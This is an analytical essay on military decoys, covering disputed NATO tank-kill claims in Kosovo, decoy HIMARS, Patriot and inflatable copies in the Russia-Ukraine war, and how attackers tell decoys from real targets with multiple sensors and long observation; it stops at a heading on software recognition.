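The likelier explanation is that nobody checked the guns properly. According to Barry's letter, pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, and NATO's analysis center thought at most 341 could have been real. The survey team recorded 20 wrecked guns, but it left "artillery positions" out of its assessment because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that they had held real equipment. Corley's group nevertheless validated hits on 389 guns and mortars. Aubin's reply to the letter does not address this. Decoys made of logs on truck wheels could have been counted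 as guns this way, so the figure of 25 decoys should be read as a minimum, and the undercount is probably largest for guns.

### What the army still had afterward

Counts of the equipment leaving Kosovo are a separate check on the damage. Fisk reported that NATO officers logged 250 tanks, all undamaged, in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. Evans (1999), in *Nato dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers*, put the number of Serbian tanks in Kosovo at 300, while Clark estimated 350. At most 50 tanks could therefore have been lost by Evans's figure, or 100 by Clark's. Even by Clark's figure, a loss of 93 would mean that at most seven tanks left later, yet thousands more soldiers left over the next three days.

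Other figures suggest heavier losses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Serbs Withdraw; KLA to Disarm*, Cohen said on June 21 that Serbian forces had left with nearly 800 tanks, personnel carriers and artillery batteries. Clark's estimates of what had been in Kosovo total 1,550 tanks, carriers and guns. The difference of about 750 is more than NATO claimed to have hit, so at least one of these counts must have been badly incomplete. Nardulli and colleagues say nobody counted the equipment leaving Kosovo, while Barry says intelligence analysts monitored perhaps 90 percent of the withdrawal. The army may also have replaced some of its losses during the war by bringing in vehicles at night. At most, the withdrawal casts doubt on the highest damage claims.

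Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations are more exact. An agreement signed in Florence in 1996 required it to report its heavy weapons every year and allowed other parties to inspect them. Between January 1999 and January 2000, the number of tanks it declared fell by nine.

The two RAND studies give different figures for the other categories, mostly because Nardulli and colleagues count only the army's weapons, while Hosmer also counts those of the Interior Ministry's police. Nardulli and colleagues list 20 fewer armored carriers, 36 fewer artillery pieces and 21 more mortars, for a net loss of 15 guns and mortars. Hosmer lists 39 fewer carriers and 28 fewer artillery pieces. He says that 19 of the lost carriers belonged to the police, which accounts for the whole difference in carriers. If his "artillery" includes mortars, as the size of his totals suggests, the remaining difference would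 be 13 guns and mortars lost by the police.

The declarations probably understate the losses. The army declared nine tanks lost, fewer than the 13 that Pavkovic admitted and the 14 that the survey team found. It also declared only one 2S1 self-propelled howitzer lost, which Haun's strike on April 8 would account for, but the survey team found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. Perhaps some of the wrecks were obsolete vehicles that Yugoslavia had never declared, or the army replaced losses from stores it had not reported. Still, a loss of 93 tanks would be very hard to hide this way if most were beyond repair. Barry reports that American and British intelligence experts met in November 1999 and concluded that the Yugoslav army was only marginally smaller than before the war.

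### The missing wrecks

Clark and Corley argued that most of the missing tanks had been hit and that the Serbs had taken them away. Armies normally clear damaged equipment from a battlefield to repair it or strip it for parts. Air Force Magazine reports that the Yugoslav army used about a hundred heavy transporters during the withdrawal, and Corley showed reporters video of vehicles hauling equipment out under tarpaulins. If Clark and Corley were right, the survey team found only wrecks too badly burned to be worth moving. Haun's experience partly supports this. Villagers told him that Serbian troops or NATO peacekeepers had towed away several damaged vehicles, and of the targets he had attacked, the Serbs had abandoned only those he hit in the last days of the war.

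The survey team looked for the gouges a 50-ton tank leaves when a recovery vehicle drags it, and reported none. But Corley told reporters that scars in the earth were clearly visible at several sites. Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the army removed many wrecks, because it had few transporters, was under constant threat of air attack and had little reason to take risks for scrap. They think some bombs missed and others did damage that crews could fix on the spot, such as a broken track.

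The dates of the strikes also count against large-scale towing. By April 30, Corley's analysts had validated only 11 strikes on tanks, so 82 of the 93 came in the last forty days. In the first nine days of June they validated about 28 strikes a day on targets of all kinds, or roughly 250. If the Serbs generally abandoned what NATO hit at the end, as Haun found, the survey team should have found far more than 64 wrecked tanks, guns and carriers. But the 250 include trucks, and the Serbs had until June 20 to leave, long enough to tow a good deal. Some towing seems certain, but probably not enough to account for most of the 67 tanks.

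Pilots also hit real vehicles that were not tanks. Barry quotes the survey team's finding that sites with a reported tank or carrier often held other destroyed vehicles, some of them civilian, and that pilots had probably misidentified some of these. A truck recorded as a tank inflates the count just as a decoy does. Empty sites are even harder to interpret, because a miss, a burned decoy and a tank that was later towed away can all leave little more than a crater.

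### Whether the count matters

Haun thinks the tank count measures the wrong thing. An army that fears air attack hides its tanks, so an effective air campaign may destroy very few of them. Heavy losses may mean the army was determined enough to keep using its tanks despite the bombing. Haun would ask instead whether the bombing stopped the army from doing what it wanted to do. By that test, he judges that the strikes on ground forces failed, because the expulsions went on and the threat to the army did not persuade Milosevic to withdraw. Clark used much the same test but judged the strikes a success, arguing that NATO had kept the army's heavy weapons hidden and ineffective.

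Barry called the idea that tank numbers were irrelevant "rubbish." He argued that if aircraft are poor at finding scattered vehicles in rough country, an air force needs to know that before its next war. He has a point that Haun does not really answer. Whether the campaign worked is a separate question from whether pilots hit what they thought they were hitting, and decoys are meant to make pilots hit the wrong things.

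Haun argues more persuasively that pilots often did not try very hard to tell decoys from real vehicles. Targets were rare and bombs were plentiful, so pilots attacked whatever they found, preferring to waste a bomb than let a tank escape. If the target disappeared when they hit it, they took it for a decoy. The number of decoys hit in Kosovo therefore depended partly on how many bombs NATO could spare and partly on how well the decoys fooled its pilots. Haun adds that decoys could matter more to an air force that relies on a limited stock of expensive guided weapons.

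## Decoys in the war in Ukraine

The Yugoslav army could leave its tanks cold under nets for weeks because no ground force threatened Kosovo. In Ukraine, though, both armies have had to move guns, fire them and run radars under constant drone surveillance since Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks decoys play a growing role because this surveillance has made launchers, aircraft and tanks so hard to hide, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Both sides also fly unarmed decoy drones to use up air defense missiles, but those help an attacker get through and don't protect anything on the ground.

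Investigators walked the bomb sites in Kosovo after the war. The fighting in Ukraine makes that impossible in most places, and much of the public evidence comes from people who make or use decoys.

### Wooden launchers and foam howitzers

The best-known Ukrainian decoy is a copy of the HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher whose guided rockets reach about 80 kilometers. In July 2022 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered the army's generals to prioritize destroying such long-range launchers. According to a Washington Post report from that August, Ukraine exploited the order by putting out wooden copies. Russian drones spotted them and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles. A senior Ukrainian official said that the copies drew at least ten Kalibrs in their first few weeks and that Ukraine then built more.

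The figure of ten comes from one unnamed official, although the Post's reporters also interviewed American officials and saw photographs of the decoys. The story is easy to believe because delay favors decoys, as it did in Kosovo. A Kalibr flies a little slower than sound and needs about 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometers, and a HIMARS crew can fire and drive away in much less time.

Some decoys were much more realistic than plywood copies. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion*, which summarizes an investigation by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, describes a HIMARS decoy that a large Ukrainian manufacturer built on a truck before the real launchers had arrived. An insider said that only the sound of the gears gave it away, and that a visiting official asked the plant's director what a HIMARS was doing there.

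Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, first made decoys to protect itself. When Russian troops approached one of its plants in February 2022, the staff dug trenches and filled them with fake weapons made of boxes, plastic and rubbish. A manager told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times, 2023) that this scared the Russians off, though they may have had other reasons to stay away. By September 2023 the company had supplied more than 250 decoys to the army, and one of its specialists said it made 10 to 15 a month.

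The workers had never seen the weapons they were copying and took the dimensions from the internet. They cut plywood stencils, carved parts from rigid foam, and added plastic pipe, old tires and scrap metal. The decoy mortar was a length of sewage pipe on a disused satellite dish. A copy of the Soviet-designed D-20 howitzer took four days to build, and one of the American M777 howitzer took two weeks. The decoy 35D6 radar took a month because it is large and has many parts. Each decoy cost between a few hundred and a few thousand euros.

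Metinvest had to keep improving the designs. A howitzer that has fired dozens of rounds has a hot barrel, which stands out on a thermal camera, so the workers added metal parts that could be heated. They also found that they could set off smoke bombs that farmers use against pests inside the fake barrel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Metinvest (2023) republished. Soldiers can heat the barrel when a drone is overhead, which is more direct than using sun-warmed water, as in Kosovo. Soldiers also have to dig the decoy in and cover it with a net, as they would a real gun. If a decoy stood too long without attracting fire, the workshop concluded that the design needed changing.

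Volunteers made cheaper decoys. Euromaidan Press describes a group in Zakarpattia, in the far west of Ukraine, that copied the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank missile launcher, using metal, wood and drainage pipe. The price of each decoy fell from about $100 to $30 as the group made more. The group sent about 200 to units that requested them, with no military oversight.

Decoys can also reveal enemy positions and informants. Ukrainian forces moved the HIMARS copies around to find out who was reporting their positions to Russia, according to Euromaidan Press, and a Ukrainian platoon commander told the Journal that his unit used decoys to work out where Russian artillery was firing from. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives a first-hand example of deception without a physical decoy. On January 5, 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and did not know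 who held a nearby trench. He made a radio call pretending to be inside the trench and in need of help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. Maurin has since founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in the subject, but his account is specific and modest enough to be credible.

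### Inflatable copies

Inflatable decoys usually cost more than foam or wooden ones, but a few soldiers can carry them in sacks. The best-documented maker is Inflatech, a Czech company that copies more than 30 types of equipment. VOA's *Czech Company Sees Boom in Market for Fake Tanks, HIMARS* (2023), a Reuters report, gives prices from $10,000 to $100,000. The synthetic-silk body of Inflatech's HIMARS decoy weighs 43 kilograms without the heater and compressor. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Inflatable Tanks* puts output in early 2023 at up to 50 decoys a month. Accounts agree that a decoy takes about ten minutes to set up, but their estimates of the crew needed range from one person, in Army Recognition, to four soldiers.

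*IDET 2023*, a report from a Czech arms fair (Fiorenza, 2023), describes Inflatech's inflatable copy of the German Leopard 2A4 tank. A small petrol or diesel engine inflates the copy, and its internal structure distributes hot air so that it looks warm to a thermal camera. Flexible reflectors and a reflective film return radar pulses. Inflatech rates the copy's "granularity" at 0.2 meters for optical sensors, 0.6 for thermal ones and 4 for electronic ones. If that means the size of the smallest detail the copy reproduces, a hull 7.7 meters long can show nearly 40 details along its length to an optical sensor, about 13 to a thermal one and about two to radar. The company claims that the copy looks real to an RQ-20, a small American reconnaissance drone, from about 1,500 meters. According to Kyiv Post, Inflatech can also mount its decoys on small tracked platforms that crews steer by radio.

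Inflatech's chief executive would not confirm that Ukraine was a customer, but Fiorenza learned at the fair in May 2023 that inflatable Leopards were going to Ukraine. Euromaidan Press found that people officially resident in Moscow held nearly half of the company.

Decoys also imitate smaller items. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* mentions mock Starlink terminals, without saying which side uses them. Starlink provides satellite internet through a flat panel that soldiers set up outdoors. Armies depend heavily on such links, and *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of satellite terminals deployed in the tens of thousands. A panel outside a cellar suggests that a command post or a drone crew is inside, so a fake one presumably makes an empty cellar look worth attacking.

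### The decoy Patriot battery

The Patriot, an American air defense system, is Ukraine's only defense against advanced Russian ballistic missiles. A battery includes a radar, launchers and generators, and Russia most wants to destroy the radar because the launchers depend on it. Two US Army air defense officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, described the decoy version of the Patriot for West Point's Modern War Institute while deployed with the American command that supports Ukraine.

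One account begins with an undated scene in eastern Ukraine. A Russian satellite picks up radio signals, and a drone crew sent to investigate finds a launcher, a generator and then the radar. Attack drones destroy the radar, and Russian state media celebrate. The next day a Patriot in the same area shoots down a ballistic missile. Russian military bloggers rewatch the video of the strike and notice that the generator is the wrong type, the interceptor missiles seem to be made of wood, and a crew member is calmly driving a tow truck up to the burning radar.

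Ukrainian soldiers make these decoys from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. These materials make the decoys cheap to repair, and the drone's camera can pick up real parts such as a generator casing or wheel.

The lack of radio signals could easily expose such a decoy, because a real Patriot radar is a powerful transmitter and a wooden one is silent. The Ukrainians address this mostly by strictly controlling the emissions of their real batteries. Other Patriot units stay in one place and transmit regularly, so a silent radar beside them would look suspicious. In Ukraine real radars are often silent too, so the Russians learn little from a radar's silence. The officers do not explain where the signals in their opening scene came from. They may have come from a real battery that had transmitted nearby and then moved.

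A crew stays near the decoy and imitates a real battery's pattern of life by repositioning the radar, launchers and camp equipment. After a strike, soldiers tend the wreckage to encourage the Russians to record a destroyed Patriot. If this succeeds, it protects the real battery for as long as Russian planners believe it is gone. The soldiers have to act convincingly. In the opening scene, the tow truck driver's lack of hurry was evidence of a decoy, because a real crew would have been worried about casualties and a second strike. The method also keeps soldiers close to something they want Russia to hit, a risk that the officers do not discuss.

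Ukrainian brigades, battalions and single batteries can run their own decoys and adapt them to the task. Units supporting troops on the move may use fewer or cruder decoys. A battery that guards a city from roughly the same area for months needs better ones, because the Russians have more time to study it.

### Why medium fidelity is often enough

Alexander and Burlison call most of these Patriot decoys "medium fidelity," meaning they look real to a reconnaissance drone at altitude but may not survive a closer look. They give two reasons why this is usually enough. Air defenses threaten the expensive drones that carry good cameras, so both sides rely on cheap ones they can afford to lose. Jamming also interferes with the drones' radio link, so analysts often have to work from low-resolution video.

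Suppose the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 250 meters of ground. Each pixel then covers about 20 centimeters, and a ten-meter launcher takes up about 50 of them, enough to show the missile containers and the angle at which they are raised. If a weak link cuts the picture to 320 pixels across, the launcher takes up about 13. At that resolution, painted wood looks the same as painted steel, and nobody could tell one model of generator from another.

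A Patriot or a HIMARS may leave at any moment, so an analyst who asks for a second drone flight risks losing a real target. *The Persistent Effectiveness of Decoys in Land Forces' Operations* (Toroi, 2024), a Romanian officer's study, argues that this pressure to strike quickly also helps decoys because it leaves less time for confirmation. Even if the Russians later recognize the decoy in their own strike video, the real battery has had time to fire or move.

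Medium-fidelity decoys offer less protection near the front. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how drones trailing a fiber-optic cable, which appeared in 2024, made much of the jamming ineffective. The cable carries a clear picture until impact, so an operator can recognize a foam howitzer in the last seconds and perhaps switch to another target. Decoys far behind the front, such as most Patriot copies, probably face fewer of these drones.

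### Russian decoys, from inflatable fighters to painted bombers

Before the invasion, Russia had inflatable decoys of equipment including MiG-31 fighters, S-300 air defense launchers and tanks. Its defense ministry ordered some from the Russian company Rusbal, and Militarnyi cites Russian media reports of at least 48 million rubles spent in 2021. Early in the war, Ukrainians made fun of the decoys for deflating on the battlefield. The chief executive of Inflatech told the Journal that older rubber decoys tended to sag in the cold and sometimes burst in the heat.

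The newest reports concern Chinese suppliers. In November 2026 The Telegraph found sellers on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces offering inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, according to Militarnyi. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, compared with at least $10,000 for an Inflatech decoy. One maker, Gauss, advertises decoys that also imitate heat and radio signals. It also sells inflatable hangars and camouflage shelters with a heat signature, to make it look as if something valuable is inside. The US Army's empty camouflage net of the 1970s worked on the same principle. Forces News reports that Chinese decoys have a reputation for being unconvincing, but buyers may accept that because of the low price.

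It is unclear how many Chinese decoys Russia has bought. The Telegraph reported that since the invasion Russia had imported at least 10 billion rubles' worth of Chinese goods under the customs code that the decoy makers use. Militarnyi warned that the code also covers sports and tourism equipment. Three days later, *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026), in the German newspaper taz, reported that Russia had imported around 110 million euros' worth of inflatable fighters, helicopters, tanks and guns. That is almost certainly the same total converted into euros, with everything under the code counted as decoys.

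Russian troops at the front leave decoys where Ukrainian drones will find them. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (Defense Express, December 2, 2026) describes a dummy launcher in plain view near real equipment that the troops had hidden much better. A drone crew that finds the dummy has a reason to stop searching. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian troops have put mannequins in trenches. Forces News mentions fake T-72 tanks in Ukraine and inflatable jets at northern Russian airfields.

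Airfields are a natural place for decoys because their locations are well known and large aircraft are hard to hide. *Second Russian MiG-29 in two days* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked Millerovo, a Russian airbase in Rostov region, and other sites one night in August 2026. The targets that Ukraine's drone commander named afterward included a MiG-29 fighter and a decoy helicopter at Millerovo. The decoy may have used up a Ukrainian drone, but it did not save the fighter.

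Russia also painted outlines of planes on the tarmac at bases deep inside the country, as satellite photographs published by NDTV show. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked some of these bases with small drones launched from cargo trucks that it had smuggled close to them, in an operation it called Spiderweb. The drones still destroyed real bombers. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* identifies the remains of three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers in satellite images of one base, Belaya.

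No public evidence shows that any drone dived on a painted aircraft, and the method of attack makes it unlikely. The drones came in low while their operators watched through onboard cameras, and from a low angle a painted plane is clearly a flat patch on the concrete. Paint might work better on an analyst counting bombers in a single blurred satellite image taken from directly overhead. But a painted plane casts no shadow, gives off no engine heat and returns no radar echo like a real aircraft's. Photo interpreters spotted the painted bomb craters at Hoa Lac because they had no shadows.

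Ukraine's security service claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft in the raid. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 as destroyed and that drone footage showed up to 23 hit. The counts could differ this much even without painted planes, because a satellite can easily miss a hole in a wing and a security service has reasons to give a high number.

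### Checking the claims of success

Russia's claims of HIMARS kills were too high. By late August 2022 the United States had delivered 16 launchers, and a US diplomat told the Post that the Russians had "claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent." The Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for. If so, all of Russia's claims up to then, at least 17, were false. Decoys may explain many of these false claims, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War suggested, but the ten Kalibrs can explain ten at most. Other weapons may also have hit decoys, and some of the remaining claims may have been misses or inventions. The Pentagon had its own reasons to report no losses, and the Post could not verify how many launchers still worked.

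The count for Patriots looks similar. Russian officials had claimed at least five systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, Alexander and Burlison write, while Ukraine had received seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots to shoot down missiles. The officers conclude that this "demonstrates the success of Ukrainian decoys." It shows that Russian damage assessment is poor, but not necessarily that decoys are the reason. NATO also claimed far more tanks in Kosovo than anyone could find, and decoys seem to have caused only a small part of that gap. The two sides may also count differently, since a Russian officer could count a single launcher as a Patriot system while Ukraine counts batteries.

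Individual claims about what a strike hit are hard to verify, because each side has reason to make its claim whether or not it is true. In July 2024, Russia said that Iskander ballistic missiles had struck two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. The commander of Ukraine's air force replied that the targets were decoys, according to *Russia claims to strike two Ukrainian Patriot systems* (2024), a Reuters report in the Oman Daily Observer.

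Russia destroyed some of the real equipment despite the decoys. In March 2024 a Russian drone filmed a missile strike on a HIMARS near Nykanorivka, in Donetsk region, the first loss of that launcher that outside analysts generally accepted. A few days later another video showed Patriot launchers burning after a strike on their convoy near Pokrovsk. But Russia had been hunting HIMARS for about 20 months before that first accepted loss, which is decent evidence that the combination of movement, concealment and decoys worked. Neither army has published the records needed to tell how much the decoys contributed.

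Metinvest is the only source for its decoys' results. The head of the workshop told the Journal that about half of the 250 decoys had been struck. *The aim is twofold* (2023), Metinvest's copy of a CNN report from a few weeks earlier, describes "hundreds" attracting Russian fire almost as soon as they were deployed. With 250 decoys, the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "attracting fire" includes near misses, and the lower figure is safer. Even a hit does not prove that the decoy fooled anyone, because a Russian crew with shells to spare may fire at something it suspects is fake, just as Haun's fellow pilots in Kosovo bombed whatever they found.

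Metinvest announced that Russia had destroyed its decoy copy of a P-18 Malakhit radar and had publicized the strike as a success. Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups* matched the Russian video to a field near the village of Novopetrivka, 55 kilometers behind the front, which shows that Russia was hunting radars that far back. Business Insider could not independently confirm the video, and Metinvest gave neither a date nor a location, so only the company's word links the video to its decoy.

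The best-known inflatable has the same weakness. In August 2024 Russia claimed to have destroyed an M270, a tracked relative of the HIMARS, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Kyiv Post repeated a Prague-based blogger's account that the Russians had lost sight of the real launcher, found what they took to be the same vehicle among trees, and fired an Iskander missile at an Inflatech copy. Forces News separately described a Russian video of a drone homing in on an M270, which Viktor Talanov identified as a decoy he had designed. Talanov is well placed to recognize his own product but also benefits from doing so. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions in passing a fake Ukrainian F-16 that Russia destroyed in late 2026, but that case would also need much more evidence.

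Toroi recommends publicizing successful decoys because the publicity makes the enemy doubt its next decision. An army that follows this advice will exaggerate its successes and keep quiet about decoys that drones inspected and ignored, which is a reason for caution about all of these stories. Ukraine's military declined to tell the Journal how widely it used decoys.

Estimates of the overall benefit are weaker still. Euromaidan Press cites unnamed experts who think systematic use could cut equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent. Toroi cites a 2012 Chinese study that gives reductions of up to 40 percent with one decoy per real target and 50 percent with three. Neither estimate is based on counted losses in Ukraine. A person who helped supply decoys to Ukrainian forces told Euromaidan Press that clumsy use can backfire, because an enemy who has spotted one decoy looks more carefully at the next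 target.

### What Western armies have done about it

Toroi writes that most Western armies, including Romania's, gave up decoys after decades in which they controlled the air and knew more than their opponents. Many officers also came to believe that modern sensors had made decoys useless. Fiorenza reports that inflatable decoys still serve as targets in NATO air-to-ground training in Sardinia, and Talanov has built copies of Soviet equipment for the British and American armies. These are used to practice attacks and do not teach a unit to protect itself.

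The US Army had an inflatable decoy HAWK battery in the 1970s, but Alexander and Burlison write that an American Patriot battery today has no decoys and no materials for making them, and relies mainly on moving between positions. The Army's manual on air defense techniques has one sentence on decoys. Army rules also require approval from at least two levels above the unit that wants to use a decoy, which for a battery means its brigade. Because air defense brigades usually work directly for the commander of the whole joint force, in practice a division or corps commander makes the decision. Ukrainian batteries often make it themselves.

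The two officers want the Army to let battery and battalion commanders use medium-fidelity decoys on their own authority, give them broken equipment to build decoys from, and include decoys in training. They anticipate the objection that a stronger opponent would have better sensors than Russia has over Ukraine. They answer that jamming, threats to satellites and a shortage of analysts would hamper any opponent, and that waiting for a perfect decoy would be expensive. This argument is plausible for a battery that needs to gain an hour. It is less convincing for a fixed site that an opponent can photograph every day for months, and the officers accept that some scenarios will require very high fidelity.

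The organization behind decoys may be harder to copy than the decoys themselves. Ukraine planned to give every brigade its own camouflage company, but had not yet done so when Euromaidan Press reported on the plan in 2024. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then the minister in charge of the arms industry, described how the system ought to work. A unit expecting new Archer howitzers would tell the makers in advance and order nine decoys: three inflatable, three plywood and three high-fidelity.

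## How an attacker tells a decoy from the real thing

Discrimination is an attacker's ability to tell decoys from real targets. An attacker can make two kinds of error, passing over a real target or accepting a decoy, and each has its own rate. If an attacker facing 20 tanks and 20 decoys strikes 18 of the tanks and 8 of the decoys, it has passed over 10 percent of the real targets and accepted 40 percent of the decoys.

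A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between missing tanks and striking decoys. An attacker who bombs all 40 objects in the valley and one who bombs none each judge 20 correctly, but the first hits every tank and the second hits none. With the same sensors, an attacker who demands less evidence before each strike will usually miss fewer tanks but hit more decoys, and demanding more evidence has the opposite effect. A better sensor or a longer look can reduce both errors.

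Defenders gain when an attacker strikes a decoy and also when the attacker ignores a real target. After bombing plywood decoys, an attacker may demand more evidence before striking and start passing over real tanks that look slightly odd. The US Army's Kiowa kit made a real helicopter look like a cheap decoy, so an attacker who learned to ignore the decoys could also have ignored the helicopter.

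### Looking closer

The simplest way to identify a decoy is to look more closely, and the equipment for this improved quickly after Kosovo. Haun, who searched for Serbian tanks with binoculars in 1999, flew over Afghanistan in 2004 with a stabilized targeting camera. From medium altitude, he could often tell from a person's walk whether they were a man or a woman. A camera that good would expose a decoy made from a log on truck wheels.

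Defenders mostly respond by keeping the observer far away or in a hurry. In Kosovo, air defenses always denied Haun either a detailed view or enough time. Flying lower did not necessarily help, because he then had to maneuver constantly to avoid ground fire and had no time to search. As the war went on he circled higher and higher, well above the official height limit, so that he could spend longer searching.

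A good enough copy can also fool someone who looks closely. Leland and Hanshaw recount that in the Second World War the British built decoy airfields with runway lamps, artificial fires and dummy bomb craters. Some British airmen tried to land on them in emergencies. Pilots in an emergency are not the most critical observers, but they do look carefully at a runway.

### A second kind of sensor

Paint and nets that fool a camera may do little against a heat sensor. Tank crews in Serbia and Bosnia covered their T-55s with nets and rubber conveyor belt, apparently from local gravel pits, and claimed that the rubber hid the tanks' heat. US Army engineers noticed the method in photographs and tested it in June 2001. They covered three American vehicles with similar materials and filmed them at night with thermal cameras (Papa and Fahlsing 2004, *Camouflaging Vehicles Using Field Expedient Materials*).

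Through a thermal camera at one kilometer, the hull and turret of a camouflaged LAV-25, a wheeled armored vehicle, were hard to make out from the left, but the hot exhaust revealed it from the right. A Humvee under nets and foil-covered bubble wrap was better hidden. The camera could still pick it out when zoomed in, though an operator might have needed much longer to find it. Papa and Fahlsing advise crews to check their camouflage through a thermal camera, since a single hot part can reveal an otherwise hidden vehicle.

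A decoy maker must put heat in the right places. A convincing copy of a LAV-25 needs a right side much hotter than its left. An evenly heated copy would pass a crude check for warmth but look wrong to anyone who knows the vehicle.

A second sensor helps an attacker reject more decoys, but it also makes the attacker miss more real tanks. Suppose a daylight camera accepts 40 percent of decoys and wrongly rejects 5 percent of real tanks, a thermal camera has the same error rates, and the two cameras' errors are independent. An attacker who strikes only what passes both tests accepts 16 percent of the decoys (0.4 × 0.4) and misses nearly 10 percent of the real tanks.

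The gain depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that a decoy that fools the first is no more likely than any other decoy to fool the second. Two daylight cameras on similar drones would mostly make the same mistakes, so the second would add little. Heat, shape and radar echo come from different physical properties, so good paint does not help a decoy match the real target's heat or radar echo. The defender can restore the 40 percent by adding a heater in the right place, but then has to buy, power and maintain one for every decoy. If the attacker adds a radar, the defender has to add reflectors as well.

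Emissions are often the first thing defenders leave out of a decoy. The US Army had a transmitter for its inflatable HAWK battery, though it was weaker than the real radar, but the draft requirement for a standard HAWK decoy set did not include one. An enemy listening for radar signals would have picked up a working battery but not the decoy. The cheaper solution is to keep the real radars quiet too, as Ukraine does with its Patriots. A signal can look just as suspicious as silence if it comes from a bare field with no vehicle or generator nearby.

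### Tracks, crews and long watching

Real equipment leaves unintended marks around it. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes how a drone unit near the Dnipro river sorts real Ukrainian positions from heat traps, plywood mock-ups and false transmitters. Footpaths gradually form around a real position. It also produces faint, related signs, such as a plume of heat from a generator, the glare of a tablet screen in night optics, or a drone taking off. The operators strike when several of these signs coincide at one point.

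The newspaper has good reason to flatter the unit and doesn't say how many mistakes the unit made. But the signs are specific and tedious to fake, though builders have tried. Leland and Hanshaw mention that the British added tank tracks in the soil and radio traffic to their dummy army in England, and that trucks in North Africa dragged devices to raise dust like moving tanks. In Ukraine, soldiers stay with the decoy Patriot batteries and act out a real crew's routine.

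An attacker can also compare pictures from different days. A truck is suspicious if it appears overnight with no tracks leading to it, or if it never moves, never warms up and stays covered in snow after the snow on nearby vehicles has melted. A crew can move its decoys at night and run heaters on timers, but it then has to do some of a real unit's work every day.

A decoy is harder to keep convincing under constant watch than during a single pass, because it has to look right the whole time. Suppose its crew makes a revealing mistake on 5 percent of days, perhaps by having two men carry a launcher or forgetting to start the generator. The chance of no mistake is 95 percent on any one day, but only about 21 percent over 30 days of continuous watching (0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times). After a single mistake, the attacker can also go back through stored images and permanently remove the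 decoy from the target list.

A real target that does nothing is hard to tell from a decoy by watching it, as with the Serbian tanks hidden under nets. Drones and analysts always have other work, and an attacker who must strike within minutes cannot wait for a crew to make a mistake.

### What a hit reveals

An attacker's last chance to identify a decoy is when the weapon hits. A tank or self-propelled gun contains fuel and ammunition, which often burn or explode. The howitzer Haun hit burst into flames, threw sparks and gave off black smoke. Decoys made of plywood and card tend to disappear when hit, which is how pilots over Kosovo recognized them.

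Haun called a strike a kill only if he saw both a direct hit and secondary explosions, which happened in three of his 73 strikes. He reported most of the others as hits. Often he could not see enough to say more, because the picture from the missile's camera cut out once he launched it.

An attacker can apply this test only after using a weapon, so it can save only the next one. Defenders can also fool it easily. A few cans of fuel inside a decoy would make a convincing fire, and the Ukrainian soldiers who tend a wrecked Patriot copy help make it look real. Fires also mislead observers when nobody has tried to deceive them. Smoke seemed to confirm Haun's strike on the barn near Viti, but there were no tanks in the building.

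### The convoy and the barn

In 2010, Haun returned to six of his strike sites. Local witnesses confirmed his report at every site where he had identified the target by sight, but not at the barn, where he had inferred the target from other signs.

The howitzer strike of April 8 involved several sensors over a few hours. First, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina. Haun flew over it and saw refugees. The radar had correctly detected movement but could not show what was moving. Then a Predator drone's operators reported two armored carriers and a tank. Haun found the vehicles by eye, and the video from his missile's seeker showed that the large one was a self-propelled gun, not a tank. It was still a real and legitimate target, and Haun was looking at it when he fired.

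Nobody saw a tank at the barn. Haun's evidence was the empty berms, the muddy tracks and a morning briefing that listed recent reports of Serbian tanks in the village. He described the site by radio and got permission to attack. But the tanks had left the day before, and the family had moved 60 sheep, a tractor and a car into the barn. The farmer and his wife were in the attached house when the first bomb hit, and they escaped into the woods.

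Haun points out that none of his indications was wrong. Serbian tanks had used the berms, made the tracks and stood in the barn. Although the three signs seemed to confirm each other, together they were little better evidence than one, because they all came from tanks having been in the village. None of them showed whether the tanks were still there. A drone watching the farm overnight would have shown that. Haun concludes that "there are no fixed targets," since a building's use can change overnight even though the building doesn't move.

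Haun and his fellow pilots bombed whatever they found in the open, because bombs were plentiful. This rule minimizes the share of real targets missed, but it also means bombing nearly every decoy. If destroying a tank is worth 50 bombs, a suspicious object is worth bombing whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 2 percent.

That calculation includes only the bombs wasted by a mistake, but the barn shows that a mistake can have other consequences. Haun's record also doesn't show how often pilots mistook decoys for real targets, because unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys, and he visited only sites near main roads.

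### Recognition by software

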